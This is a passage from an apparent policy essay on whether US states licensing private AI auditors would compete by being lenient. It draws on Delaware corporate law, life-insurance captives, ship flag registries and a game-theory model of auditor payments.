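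The company could also lobby Country B to change its mind. Hadfield and Clark expect this and don't seem troubled by it, since B would remain free to reverse its decision. They add that a poorer country could profitably free-ride on the oversight of others, and they allow for mutual recognition between governments. But free-riding is safe only if another government is overseeing the auditors properly. Suppose California accepts Connecticut's licences to save money, while Connecticut issues them easily to attract auditors. Then neither state is checking the auditors properly, and a developer has a strong reason to prefer one licensed in Connecticut.

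### Competition for corporate charters

People have long claimed that American states compete for legal business. A company may incorporate in any state, wherever it operates, and other states accept that the chosen state's law governs relations between its managers and shareholders. Over half of the largest American companies have chosen Delaware, which earns a large share of its revenue from corporate taxes and fees.

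William Cary, a former chairman of the SEC, attacked this system in 1974 in *Federalism and Corporate Law*. Cary argued that managers had a large say in where a company incorporated, so a state that wanted the revenue had to please them. Delaware had done this by weakening shareholder protections, and other states had followed in a "race for the bottom". Cary wanted Congress to set minimum standards.

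Ralph Winter replied in 1977, in *State Law, Shareholder Protection, and the Theory of the Corporation*, that if Delaware's law let managers take money from shareholders, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies. Those companies would have more trouble raising money and would be easier for a rival to take over. Managers would therefore have a reason to choose a state whose law investors liked, and states would compete to provide good law.

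Later research hasn't settled the matter. Robert Daines found in 2001 that Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies elsewhere, which supports Winter. Guhan Subramanian found in 2004 that this advantage had held only for smaller companies and had disappeared after 1996. Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen found in 2003 that states whose laws helped managers resist takeovers were better at keeping and attracting companies, which fits Cary's account better. Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar argued in 2002 that states other than Delaware hardly competed, because they had little to gain.

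Kahan and Kamar's argument gives reason to doubt that states would compete to license AI auditors, since only a handful of frontier developers will need an audit and the fees may be too small to attract most states. But losing an important company can prompt a state to compete again. Tesla moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package. The next year, Delaware loosened its rules on deals between companies and their controlling shareholders.

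Winter's reply is weaker for AI than for company law, where it works because the people a bad law would hurt are investors, who can protect themselves by paying less for the shares. Most of the people a badly audited model might hurt have no deal with the developer that they could adjust in this way. Someone who loses their savings in a cyberattack may never have bought anything from the company whose model the attackers used. Investors would pay less for the developer's shares only to the extent that they expected the developer to pay for the damage.

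### Life insurers and their captives

Life insurance gives clearer evidence that companies will move business to lenient states when other people bear the risk. American life insurers moved liabilities, the money they expected to owe policyholders, to lightly regulated companies in their own groups. According to *Shadow Insurance* (Koijen and Yogo, 2016), the liabilities moved this way grew from $11 billion in 2002 to $364 billion in 2012.

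The shift followed two rule changes. From 2000, new rules from the association of state insurance regulators made insurers hold much larger reserves against certain new policies. In 2002, South Carolina let life insurers set up "captives", companies that mainly reinsure policies sold by other companies in the same group. Captives faced looser capital rules. An insurer could sell a policy, pass the liability to its captive in South Carolina, and hold less in reserve overall, even though the risk stayed within the group.

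Other states followed. In 2007, Vermont introduced a special kind of captive that South Carolina had created in 2004, and required captives to hold only $250,000 of equity. By 2013, 26 states had some version of these laws. Koijen and Yogo, citing earlier work, say states competed for captives because they wanted jobs and tax revenue. The captive's state didn't directly bear the risk. If a captive failed, the liability went back to the company that had sold the policy. If that company also failed, the liability passed to the guaranty associations of the states where it had sold its policies.

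The use of captive reinsurance closely resembles the argument about AI auditors. South Carolina and Vermont correspond to the lenient licensor, and the states where insurers sold policies correspond to the states of use. Insurers could also take credit for the captive's reinsurance when calculating their own reserves, which was something like recognition.

Koijen and Yogo studied the annual reinsurance filings of American life insurers from 2002 to 2012, which record who took on each liability and where. They counted a reinsurer as a "shadow" reinsurer if it belonged to the insurer's own group, was not authorised in the insurer's home state, and was not rated by A.M. Best. By 2012, the insurers that used shadow reinsurers were passing them 25 cents of every dollar insured, up from 2 cents in 2002.

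The location of the business suggests that leniency mattered. South Carolina and Vermont had almost none of the reinsurance within insurance groups in 2002 but 19% of it by 2012, while their share of reinsurance between unrelated companies stayed low. If the two states had simply become good places for reinsurance, unrelated reinsurers would probably have moved there too.

Tax laws as well as capital rules attracted insurers to Bermuda, Barbados and the Cayman Islands, whose share of within-group reinsurance rose from 9% to 46%. Koijen and Yogo couldn't separate the two motives with public data. The reserve rules can't explain all of the movement, because insurers also moved annuities, especially after 2007, and those rules didn't apply to annuities.

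In 2012, only 78 of 521 insurers used shadow reinsurance, but they were much larger on average than the rest and had 48% of the market. Setting up a captive reinsurer has fixed costs, so it makes more sense for a big company. Frontier developers are all big companies, and applying for a second auditor's licence would presumably cost far less than setting up a reinsurer.

Koijen and Yogo estimated that the average company using shadow insurance would have had to raise its prices by about 10% without it, so customers benefited. The risks are harder to measure because captives' accounts were mostly secret, but Iowa published the accounts of eight of its captives. Under the rules that applied to ordinary insurers, six had significantly negative equity, and the eight together were $2.7 billion short in 2014.

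Koijen and Yogo then assumed that captives in general had no equity under those rules, and that the liabilities they took on were as risky as those the insurers kept. Under these assumptions, the average company using shadow insurance would be 3.5 times as likely to default within ten years. The industry's expected losses would be $14.4 billion, or 26% of what the states' guaranty funds could pay. Koijen and Yogo say they can't tell whether captives created serious danger or merely offset reserve rules that were too strict.

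California's six-week audit might be too strict as well. If so, a developer that chose Connecticut would save money and do no harm. But a state that profits from lenient terms has little reason to check whether they are safe, and the states that bear the risk may lack the information to check. Even insurance regulators in other states could not see the captives' accounts. An Illinois official who wanted to check a Connecticut-licensed audit would have a similar problem with redacted reports.

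## The case that a lenient licence would be worth little

Life insurers gained from South Carolina's captives only because they could take credit for the reinsurance when calculating their own reserves. An auditor's licence from a lenient state would likewise be worth having only if it were accepted elsewhere. Critics can argue that other states, insurers and customers would refuse weak licences. The argument that developers would seek the most lenient state depends on every state accepting every licence.

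### States that refuse the licence

Connecticut can license Alder on any terms it likes, but it can't make California accept Alder's audit. California could require every large developer that sells there to use an auditor that meets California's terms. In the earlier cost example, the lenient licence saved $21 million, so a developer that would lose more than that by leaving California would choose an auditor with the strict licence. About one American in nine lives in California, and every company covered by the Illinois law has at least $500 million in revenue, so one that sells mainly in the United States would put roughly $55 million or more of sales a year at risk. If other states accepted the strict audit, a developer that had bought it would have no reason to buy the lenient one too.

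States already set terms for goods that other states produce. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs bred in tight confinement, although nearly all the farms affected were outside California. Countries similarly inspect foreign ships in port. Congress could stop states from setting such terms for AI, but has not.

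In his 1995 book *Trading Up*, the political scientist David Vogel described how a large, strict market can raise standards elsewhere. He called this the "California effect", after the state's limits on car exhaust. Federal law lets California set stricter limits than the national ones. Carmakers met California's limits because the market was too big to abandon. Other states then adopted them, and in 1990 Congress raised the national standards to about California's level.

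Vogel contrasted this with the "Delaware effect", the race for the bottom that Cary saw in company law. California accepts a Delaware company's charter, but a car sold in California must meet California's limits wherever its maker is based. AI auditing could follow either pattern, depending on whether states accept licences issued elsewhere or insist on their own terms.

The California effect might be stronger for AI than for cars. A carmaker can build a cleaner version for California and sell the dirtier one in Ohio. An AI developer usually sells the same model in both states, so if California's auditor finds a fault and the developer retrains the model, people in Ohio are safer too.

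But a developer can keep a model out of a strict market. In 2024 Meta withheld its Llama models that handle images from the European Union, citing unpredictable regulation, although the EU has far more people than California. A developer could also switch on extra safeguards only for Californians, leaving people in Ohio without them.

For a lenient licence to be worth little, California also has to be willing to refuse weak auditors. Its new register involves no test of competence, so it would probably not keep them out. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the state's two auditing bills because they would create a regime specific to California and add to regulatory fragmentation. OpenAI supported both bills and asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements.

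The trade association's complaint suggests that software companies expect California's terms to affect them. They would also make the same complaint when asking California to accept other states' licences. If five states each required a different audit, a developer could reasonably object to paying five times for much the same work. California's budget officials might agree, since accepting Connecticut's list would save the cost of a licensing office.

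Small states could probably save the cost of their own checks without much harm, as long as California kept refusing weak licences and developers still bought the strict audit. The market-access argument therefore depends on only one or two large states paying for checks and resisting lobbying. Developers would presumably direct most of their lobbying at those states.

### Customers, insurers and courts

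A developer may also want an audit to reassure people who don't have to accept it. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, expects that large businesses may demand audits before buying AI models, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). They would want to know that a model works as promised and poses no hidden risks. Insurers and investors could also force audits. Courts in Connecticut and California can decide how little weight to give an audit.

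An insurer that could recognise a lax audit would charge the developer a higher premium. In the earlier example, the lenient licence added $50 million of expected damage. An insurer that covered all of it would raise the premium by about that much, which is more than the $21 million the developer saved. If the insurer couldn't tell the two licences apart, it would charge the same premium for both, and the developer would keep its saving.

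Insurers may well have trouble telling lenient licences from strict ones. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers can't see which models their customers run, how they govern them, or whether their claimed risk controls exist. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such controls. Certificates may also be hard to compare because auditors do different kinds of work. According to Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, some firms test systems technically, some bring in doctors or hiring managers to judge performance in their own field, and others sell software that lets a company run its own tests.

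CSIS is describing insurers of the many businesses that use AI. An insurer of frontier developers would have only a few clients, so it could afford to send its own experts to each. It would still have limited reason to worry about the worst outcomes, because it pays only up to the policy's limit. If the limit is $1 billion and a disaster costs $50 billion, the insurer bears 2% of the loss.

Customers, too, care about only some of the risks. A hospital wants to know whether a model gives its doctors correct answers, but it has little reason to pay more for an extra month of auditing to check whether the model would help a stranger make a biological weapon.

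A legislature could also prevent courts from discounting a weak certificate. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers who voluntarily submit to a government-authorised private body should be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. The private bodies would compete on cost, methods of verification and technical standards. The proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. It would need them, because protection from lawsuits can be worth a great deal to a developer even if the certificate impresses nobody. Connecticut and California offer much less protection, so a weak licence is worth less to a developer there.

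### A few companies that many people watch

Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, and journalists, researchers, attorneys general and rival companies follow them closely. If a developer moved its audit to the most lenient state just before a risky release, somebody would probably notice. The life insurers that used captives were less conspicuous, because there were dozens of them and the captives' accounts were mostly secret.

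This scrutiny would most deter the first developer to hire a Connecticut-licensed auditor. If every developer used one, the choice would look normal, as incorporating in Delaware does. Outsiders can also see which auditor a developer hired more easily than what the auditor failed to check, which they may learn only after something has gone wrong.

### Regulatory markets

In Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, companies choose their private regulator, but the government sets the targets, and a regulator that misses them can lose its licence. This is meant to keep companies from choosing how safe to be. The targets can be numbers or principles, such as public confidence in road safety. Private regulators choose how to meet them. One that oversees self-driving cars might require access to the cars' data and use machine learning to spot dangerous driving, while a rival might find a cheaper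 method.

Licensing by several governments could even reward strictness. In Hadfield and Clark's facial-recognition example, three of the seven regulators are licensed in all three countries and the other four in only two. A company may therefore prefer a strict regulator with three licences to a lenient one with two.

They concede that such a market may not work with only two or three AI companies, because each private regulator needs several clients and must be at risk of losing them. Frontier AI may be close to that limit. They suggest capping each regulator's market share and making it easy for companies to switch. But easier switching would also help companies drop a regulator that finds too many faults.

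The government would also need its own technical experts. After a well-publicised accident, legislators might dictate methods, which would weaken the private regulators' authority. The extra layer could make the system harder to understand and easier to exploit. But a government would have perhaps five or ten private regulators to watch instead of 1,000 companies, and each regulator would have a reason to report rivals that cheated.

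A more basic difficulty for the government is noticing bad results. Road accidents happen every day, so a careless regulator of self-driving cars would soon have a poor safety record. But AI catastrophes should be rare even if auditors are careless. In the earlier example, the lenient licence let an extra fault through in 5% of audits, and 2% of those faults led to disaster, which is one extra disaster per 1,000 audits. If auditors did ten such audits a year, a licensor that relied on disasters to reveal the problem would wait about a century, on average, for the first extra one.

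Repeating some of the audits would be much quicker, since about one in 20 repeat audits would find a fault that the first auditor had missed. But the licensor would have to want to find these faults and employ people who could.

Hadfield and Clark's own example for frontier models relies more on judgement than on results. A panel of experts would license companies to test whether AI models could help people make biological weapons. The tests would have to justify "high confidence" that a model was not vulnerable to such misuse, and the panel would decide what counted as that. This seems sensible when nobody can measure the outcome directly, but two states could adopt the same wording, appoint different experts and end up with very different standards.

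### A model of vigilant auditors

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to study how a government could pay for good auditing when it can't tell good auditors from bad ones. Its main finding is that punishing auditors for what they miss may work better than rewarding them for what they catch.

The model has one government, 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Each auditor decides whether to invest in good methods. Each company sees what its auditor has decided and may take precautions always, never, or only if the auditor has invested. Over time, auditors and companies copy whichever of their peers are doing best.

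Companies race each other for a prize. In the main illustration, a careless company works 1.5 times as fast as a careful one but has a 60% chance of a disaster that wipes out its gains. If the small cost of precautions is ignored, the choices work out as follows:

- Two careful companies can each expect half the prize.
- A careless company racing a careful one can expect 60% of the prize, because it has a 40% chance of avoiding disaster and the prize is worth 1.5 times as much when it comes sooner.
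- Two careless companies can each expect only 30%.

So each company is tempted to be careless, although they would do better if both were careful. A good auditor can change this by catching 60% of careless companies and slowing those it catches to half the speed of a careful one. A careless company racing a careful one can then expect about 44% of the prize, less than the 50% it would get by being careful.

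But good auditing is expensive. Without government money, a good auditor loses 1, while a poor auditor, which never catches anyone, breaks even. The government can pay auditors 1.2 in two ways. Under a bounty scheme, it pays an auditor only for catching a careless company. Under a vigilant scheme, it pays every auditor but takes the money back from any that missed careless behaviour. The table shows what auditors earn once companies have learned to be careful only when they have a good auditor.

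| | Good auditor | Poor auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty scheme | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant scheme | 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 | 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 |

The bounty scheme fails because good auditing scares companies into being careful, which leaves auditors with no careless companies to catch. Auditors then stop investing in good auditing, and companies become careless again. Under the vigilant scheme, good auditing pays, so many auditors invest in it, though some grow complacent once companies are behaving well.

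In the model, a government regulator as good at catching carelessness as the best auditors would deter it more reliably, but it would also slow companies down when the risk was low enough for society to prefer speed. Auditors slow companies down less in those cases, because many stop investing when they can't change what companies do.

Losing a licence is much like losing the vigilant payment, so the model gives Hadfield and Clark some support, but it does not show that the threat would survive competition between states. The model has only one government, and it pairs companies with auditors, so companies can't shop for a lenient one. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024), the journal version, acknowledges that the model does not cover what determines competition between private regulators. It also finds that the benefits are weaker with about ten AI companies, which is closer to the number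 of frontier developers, than with 50.

Bova and colleagues point out a further problem with the model, which assumes that good auditors affect all companies equally. This is no longer true if different countries have different rules.

Suppose a second government also pays auditors 1.2 but never checks whether they missed carelessness. A poor auditor there keeps the full 1.2, while a good auditor under the vigilant government earns 0.2. If companies may use auditors from either place, auditors will want to work under the second government. This extension is not part of the published model, but it suggests that one state's checks could fail if another state accepted the same auditors and did not check their work.

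### Compulsory and voluntary verification

Fathom wants competing IVOs but thinks competition suits some kinds of verification better than others. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI. For harms to people and property, it prefers a voluntary system, in which developers would seek verification to win customers, gain legal clarity and obtain insurance. It says a competitive marketplace fits the voluntary tier "more naturally than the mandatory one". It leaves open whether there should be one IVO or several.

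Fathom has an interest in the IVO model's success, so its doubt about competition in the compulsory tier is worth taking seriously. The doubt is also reasonable, because a certificate known to be easy to get won't persuade many people, and persuading somebody is why a developer volunteers for an audit. A developer that must have an audit may want only the cheapest one the law accepts, without much caring whether it persuades anyone.

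Fathom's earlier proposal that states should recognise each other's outcomes and standards was for a voluntary system. Its comparison with drivers' licences would be misleading if a legislature applied it to compulsory audits. States accept each other's drivers' licences, but drivers generally have to get theirs where they live. A Californian who fails the driving test can't get a licence in an easier state and use it at home. Under the imagined Illinois amendment, however, a developer could hire an auditor from whichever state had the easiest terms.

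## Did countries compete for ships by being lenient?

For a century, shipowners have had much the same freedom that the imagined Illinois amendment would give AI developers. A Greek company can register a ship in Liberia, never send it there, and still trade with ports all over the world. Countries did compete for these ships, but on taxes and wages at least as much as on safety. The registries with the most business today are not the most lenient.

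### How an open registry earns money

A traditional ship register accepts only ships with a real tie to the country, such as a local owner. An open registry also accepts foreign owners, and its critics call it a flag of convenience. Once the owner pays a fee and meets a few conditions, such as a limit on the ship's age, the ship legally becomes Liberian or Panamanian, for example (Vuillemey 2020, *Evading Corporate Responsibilities*).

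The registry usually also collects a yearly tonnage tax based on the ship's size, not its profits, and it can charge for services such as issuing crew certificates and recording mortgages. Each ship costs the registry little because classification societies do most of the inspecting and the owner pays them. A country therefore needs no shipyards, sailors or busy ports to enter the business.

A country hardly needs its own officials to register ships. Private companies in the United States run the registries of Liberia and the Marshall Islands. Liberia's registry kept operating from American offices during the civil war of the 1990s, when the country at times barely had a government.

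Liberia earns little from each ship. Its maritime revenue is about $30 million in 2026, according to an estimate in allAfrica's *Liberia Widens Lead As World's Top Ship Registry* (2026). With 6,167 ships, that is roughly $5,000 a ship. The total is probably a few per cent of Liberia's national budget but would be only about 0.1% of Connecticut's. A poor country may compete hard for a sum that would matter little to an American state. This supports Kahan and Kamar's doubt that most US states would bother to compete for legal business.

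### Why owners moved

In 1922, American owners moved two passenger liners to Panama's flag, partly so that they could serve alcohol at sea during Prohibition. Later owners mostly wanted to save on taxes and crews. Many traditional maritime countries taxed shipping profits and required owners to employ local citizens. The US Maritime Administration estimated in 2011 that crewing a US-flag ship cost about five times as much as crewing a comparable foreign-flag ship. An owner who changed flag could make these savings without cutting back on repairs.

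Changing flag could also free an owner from safety and environmental rules. Vuillemey tried to measure how much this mattered by tracking 1,715 large merchant ships, month by month, from the shipyard until they sank or were scrapped between 2000 and 2019.

Open registries grew partly because owners moved their ships to them, not only because new shipping companies replaced old ones. The same ship under the same owner was 12 to 13 percentage points more likely to fly a flag of convenience in the 2010s than before 1990.

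Owners were also more likely to move a ship to a flag of convenience when freight rates were low. Taxes on profits can't easily explain this, because owners then have little profit to tax. They still have to pay for crews and repairs, so they were probably trying to save on wages, safety or both.

Vuillemey also found that after a company lost a ship at sea, it was more likely to change the flags of its other ships within three months, which he attributes to the loss leaving the company short of money. But the result is only weakly significant, and the move to flags of convenience is no longer significant when more countries are counted as offering such flags.

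The most direct evidence on leniency comes from owners' choice of flags. Vuillemey counted how many international maritime conventions each country had ratified, and found that when a ship changed flag, the new country tended to have ratified fewer than the old one. Owners seem to have moved ageing ships to countries that had accepted fewer rules. But ratification is a rough measure, because a country can ratify a convention without enforcing it. Vuillemey also used each country's ratification record as of August 2020, even for ships that had flown its flag decades earlier.

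### The genuine link

Article 91 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets each country set its own conditions for registering ships, but it requires a "genuine link" between the country and the ship. This requirement appears to forbid shopping for a lenient registry, but the convention does not define the link, and legal scholars disagree about what it requires.

Attempts to give the phrase "genuine link" some force have mostly failed. The 1958 Convention on the High Seas already contained it. The next year, what is now the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, left Liberia and Panama off a safety committee that reserved seats for the "largest ship-owning nations". Liberia had the third-largest registered fleet and Panama the eighth, but foreigners owned most of the ships. The International Court of Justice decided in 1960 that the ranking depended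 on registered tonnage, and it did not consider the genuine link relevant.

In 1986, a UN conference adopted a treaty that would have required a flag state's citizens to share in owning or crewing its ships. To come into force, it needed 40 countries with at least 25% of the world's tonnage to join, and it has never done so.

In 1999, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ruled on Guinea's seizure of the *Saiga*, a tanker that flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. Guinea argued that the ship had no genuine link with Saint Vincent. The tribunal ruled that the genuine link requirement exists to make flag states supervise their ships better, and does not give other countries grounds to challenge a registration. In 2014, in a case about the Panamanian tanker *Virginia G*, it added that a country does not have to establish a genuine link before it grants its flag.

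A stricter definition might not have changed much, because an owner can create a local company to hold the ship. By 2020, about 90% of registered shipowners worldwide were subsidiaries with one ship, according to Vuillemey. A state that licensed only local AI auditors would have a similar problem, because Birch could rent a small office in Hartford.

### Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands

Panama's registry grew between the two world wars. Liberia opened its own in 1948 with the help of Edward Stettinius, a former US secretary of state. By the late 1960s Liberia had the world's largest registered fleet. Panama's fleet became the largest in the early 1990s, during Liberia's civil war. The American company that then ran Liberia's registry also built up a new one for the Marshall Islands, so owners nervous about Liberia could change flag and still deal with the same company.

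Vuillemey measured the overall growth of flags of convenience using a list from the International Transport Workers' Federation, a group of unions that campaigns against them. The listed countries had 30.4% of the world's tonnage in 1980 and 55.1% in 2019. On a broader list, which adds 15 other open registries, the share rose from 42.2% to 75.4%. The share rose most for container ships, from 19.6% to 82.3% on the broader list. Almost half of oil tanker tonnage was already under such flags in 1980, which Vuillemey attributes to owners' reactions to oil spills such as the *Torrey Canyon* spill in 1967.

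By January 2025, 70% of the world's shipping capacity was under foreign flags, according to the *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Greek owners, who have the largest fleet, kept 88% of their capacity under foreign flags.

The table's 2025 shares come from that review. The 2026 shares are each registry's capacity, from UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport*, divided by the world total of 2.53 billion deadweight tons. *A Growing, Aging Global Fleet Faces a New Era of Shipping Disruption* (Schuler, 2026) reports that total from UNCTAD's 2026 review. Deadweight tons measure the weight a ship can carry. The last column comes from allAfrica and uses gross tonnage, which measures a ship's internal volume.

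| Registry | Share of world capacity, January 2025 | Share, January 2026 | Change in gross tonnage, January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 17.4% | 17.7% | +8.7% |
| Panama | 15.2% | 13.8% | −15% |
| Marshall Islands | 12.5% | 12.6% | +8.7% |

These figures show that owners like open registries, but not that they like lax ones. Vuillemey defines flags of convenience as countries that sell their flag without checking whether ships meet international standards. The ITF's list of flags of convenience includes Liberia and the Marshall Islands, but we need the casualty evidence to tell whether those two neglect safety.

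### Were ships under open flags less safe?

*Flag states and safety* (Alderton and Winchester, 2002) compared accident rates by flag from 1997 to 1999, using the Lloyd's casualty database. On average, flags of convenience had a worse record than national flags and the second registers that some traditional maritime countries had set up on easier terms to keep their shipowners.

The open registries varied widely around the average, and the newer, faster-growing ones were the most likely to have bad records. A new registry has no reputation to attract clients and few existing clients to lose, so easy terms may be the best thing it can offer. A third or fourth state that began licensing AI auditors after 2029 could be in the same position, because Connecticut and California would already have the established firms.

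Accident rates by flag can be misleading, because some flags attract older ships. In an invented example, old ships have a 0.8% chance of sinking each year and new ships have a 0.2% chance, whatever flag they fly. A registry with 80% old ships would lose 0.68% of its fleet each year, and one with 20% old ships would lose 0.32%. The first registry would look more than twice as dangerous, although its officials may be just as careful.

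If owners of worn-out ships choose a flag because it accepts ships that others reject, they are shopping for a lenient licensor, even if the flag does nothing to make the ships worse. The figures are misleading about shopping only if old ships register under a flag for some other reason, such as low fees.

Shipping has become much safer even as open registries have grown. The insurer Allianz puts worldwide losses at more than 200 ships a year in the early 1990s, and counted 27 in 2024. Better navigation and tougher international rules account for some of the fall, which might have been faster without open registries.

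The largest open registries also now score much like the largest national ones. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, rates flag states on 19 criteria, including their inspection records and the conventions they have ratified. According to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026), the five largest open registries (the Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and Panama) each had at most one possible weakness, as did China, Greece and Japan.

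This test is fairly easy to pass. Panama passes it even though European port inspectors put the country in their middle group rather than their best, according to Lloyd's List. Shipowners also have an interest in making the flags they use look respectable. Still, a registry that competed mainly by ignoring international rules would struggle to score well on a list that includes ratifications and other countries' inspection results.

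### A race to the bottom, or to the middle?

The US government has revived the claim that flag states race to the bottom. In May 2025, the Federal Maritime Commission opened an inquiry with its *Investigation Into Flags of Convenience and Unfavorable Conditions* (2025). According to Shipping Australia's *US launches investigation into flagging practices / global shipping regulatory system*, the commission argued that countries compete for fees by registering ships with little or no oversight, which also saves them the cost of inspections. Louis Sola, the commission's chairman at the time, added in *Statement of Chairman Louis E. Sola on FMC Investigation* that unscrupulous owners often take refuge in registries that care little about compliance.

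Commissioner Rebecca Dye told a hearing that "initial indications" supported this account, according to MarineLink (2025). But she spoke before the public comment period had closed, and the commission had already described a race to the bottom in its order opening the inquiry, so her testimony is stronger evidence of the commission's suspicions than of its findings.

Nik Winchester of the Seafarers International Research Centre at Cardiff University made a similar argument when commenting on a 2003 audit of flag states. He said that strict regulation affects how attractive a flag is to shipowners, so profit conflicts with effective regulation and takes priority over it.

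In *Flagging Standards* (2006), DeSombre agrees that open registration can encourage countries to compete by being lax. But she finds that governments, international organisations and private groups can make low standards a disadvantage by shutting substandard ships out of things their owners want. Port officials can detain a ship, dockworkers can refuse to unload it, and countries can refuse to buy fish from boats under certain flags. An open registry that wants to attract owners who care about avoiding these penalties then has to raise its standards.

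Meanwhile, traditional maritime countries lowered their own standards somewhat to keep shipowners from leaving. In 1987, Norway opened a second register that let owners hire foreign sailors at foreign wages and keep the Norwegian flag. Denmark and Portugal opened similar registers, and all three are among the world's 20 largest flags by capacity. DeSombre describes the result as a competition for the middle ground.

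In a simple race to the bottom, the laxest registries should have most of the ships, whereas DeSombre's account implies that most owners should prefer a flag that is cheap but respectable. The size of the Liberian and Marshall Islands registries fits her account better. The largest registries now sell themselves on compliance, predictable prices and 24-hour service, according to The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* (2026). The trade magazine's description is flattering, but it shows what the registries think their clients want. Liberia has attracted 28% of newly built tonnage over the past two years, far more than its share of the existing fleet.

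Not every flag falls within DeSombre's middle ground. UNCTAD reports that some small flags have grown quickly in recent years, apparently because of tankers that evade sanctions. The Maritime Executive's *Shipping Nations Call for Cooperation Warning of Emerging Two-Tier System* reports that a group of 18 shipping nations has warned that a two-tier system is emerging.

### What flag states must now do

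Article 94 of the Law of the Sea Convention requires a flag state to exercise effective control over its ships, including their safety, equipment and crews. A country that believes a flag state has failed to do this may report the facts to that state. The flag state must then investigate and, "if appropriate", act, so it judges the complaint against itself.

Malta faced few consequences when the *Erika*, a tanker flying its flag, sank off France in 1999 and polluted the coast. According to the ITF, Malta avoided any share of the responsibility, and nobody could trace the owner, who eventually came forward voluntarily. The ITF has long opposed open registries, but it is correct that the convention provides no automatic penalty for a flag state whose ship causes harm.

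The IMO has tried to make flag states more careful by auditing them. It began with voluntary audits in the 2000s and made them compulsory for all members from January 2016, intending to audit each one about every seven years. Officials from other member countries visit and check whether the government has turned the IMO's conventions into national law, employs enough qualified people, investigates serious accidents, and supervises the classification societies that inspect ships on its behalf. If they find failures, the government must write a plan to correct them.

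An audit of this kind can embarrass a government and give honest officials an argument for a larger budget. But the IMO can't fine a country, close its registry or stop its ships from sailing. The auditors also examine the government rather than its ships, so a country with good laws and tidy records could do well even if its inspectors overlooked rusty hulls. And the seven years between audits are long enough for a new registry to attract hundreds of old ships.

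The IMO's newest work on registration is even weaker. According to UNCTAD, the IMO's legal committee is preparing guidelines or best practices for ship registries, partly to deal with fraudulent registrations, but countries will not have to follow them.

A federal audit of state licensors would have the same limits if it could only publish findings and request a plan to correct any problems. California could use those findings to reject Connecticut's licences. But if every state had to accept every licence, Connecticut's would remain valid nationwide even after a poor report.

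### Where leniency paid

The clearest case of owners seeking a lenient flag is the scrapping of old ships. Breaking up a large ship safely is expensive, so owners often sell it to a dealer, who sends it to a beach in Bangladesh, India or Pakistan. Workers there take it apart in dangerous conditions. Many ships change flag just before this trip.

In Vuillemey's sample, 4.9% of the ships scrapped in 2000 had changed flag in their last three months, compared with 55.2% of those scrapped in 2019. The countries they switched to had far worse inspection records and had ratified fewer conventions than the countries they left. Palau, with fewer than 20,000 people, supplied 59.5% of these last-voyage flags in 2019, although it had about 0.3% of the world's shipping capacity in 2025, according to UNCTAD.

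A European rule shows why an owner might change a ship's flag before its last voyage. Since the end of 2018, large ships under the flag of an EU country have had to go to an approved recycling yard, and the EU has approved none in South Asia. An owner can avoid the rule by switching to a non-EU flag. The rule can't explain the whole trend, because such switches were already common in 2018.

An owner normally cares how ports, insurers and customers will treat a ship next year. That concern disappears on the ship's last voyage, so a flag with a bad reputation does the owner almost no harm. The nearest equivalent in AI might be a developer that is running out of money and needs one successful release to survive. Such a company would have little use for an auditor whose good reputation would only help it years later.

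Among ships with years of trade ahead of them, leniency on safety seems to have attracted mainly older ships, and mainly to new registries. It may well have helped Panama and Liberia too when their registries were new, but low taxes and cheap crews also attracted owners then, and nobody can now separate the effects. Liberia's ships now average 12.6 years old and Panama's 19.5.

Panama's large ship registry became stricter in 2025. It stopped accepting tankers and bulk carriers older than 15 years, after finding that older ships accounted for most detentions of Panamanian ships abroad. It also removed ships linked to sanctions evasion. Its fleet shrank by only 1.9% that year, according to Lloyd's List.

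The 15% fall in 2026 was due mainly, if not entirely, to China's response after Panama removed a Hong Kong company's subsidiaries from two ports on its canal. Chinese officials began to examine Panamanian ships more closely, and some Chinese leasing companies refused to finance new ships unless the owners chose a different flag. Many owners considered Liberia and the Marshall Islands instead, allAfrica reports. So Panama appears to have lost far more business by displeasing a country its ships visit than by turning away old ships.

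The comparison with AI auditors is less reassuring in one respect. Liberia could raise its safety standards and still attract shipowners with low taxes and cheap foreign crews, but an auditor's licence from Connecticut gives the developer no tax break or cheaper staff. In the earlier example, the developer's entire $21 million saving came from lighter scrutiny and fewer delays. Connecticut could try to attract business with quick decisions and knowledgeable officials, but it would probably have to lower its requirements to save a developer that much money.

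## Did ship inspectors compete by being lenient, and what did IACS do?

Shipowners who are content with the Liberian flag can still look for a more lenient inspector, because Liberia leaves most inspection to classification societies and lets owners choose among those it has authorised. By 2000 this kind of auditor shopping was common enough in shipping for European officials to call it "class-hopping". IACS, the societies' association, responded with common technical rules, audits of its members and a procedure for ships that change society. These measures made it hard for owners to escape repairs that an inspector had already ordered, but did much less about inspectors who failed to order needed repairs.

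### One inspector, two jobs

IACS's *Classification societies* traces ship classification to marine insurers at Lloyd's coffee house in London, who formed a committee in 1760 to assess the ships that owners asked them to cover. The committee graded each hull A, E, I, O or U, and its equipment good, middling or bad. Classification societies have since dropped most such grades, so a ship is now either "in class" or out of it.

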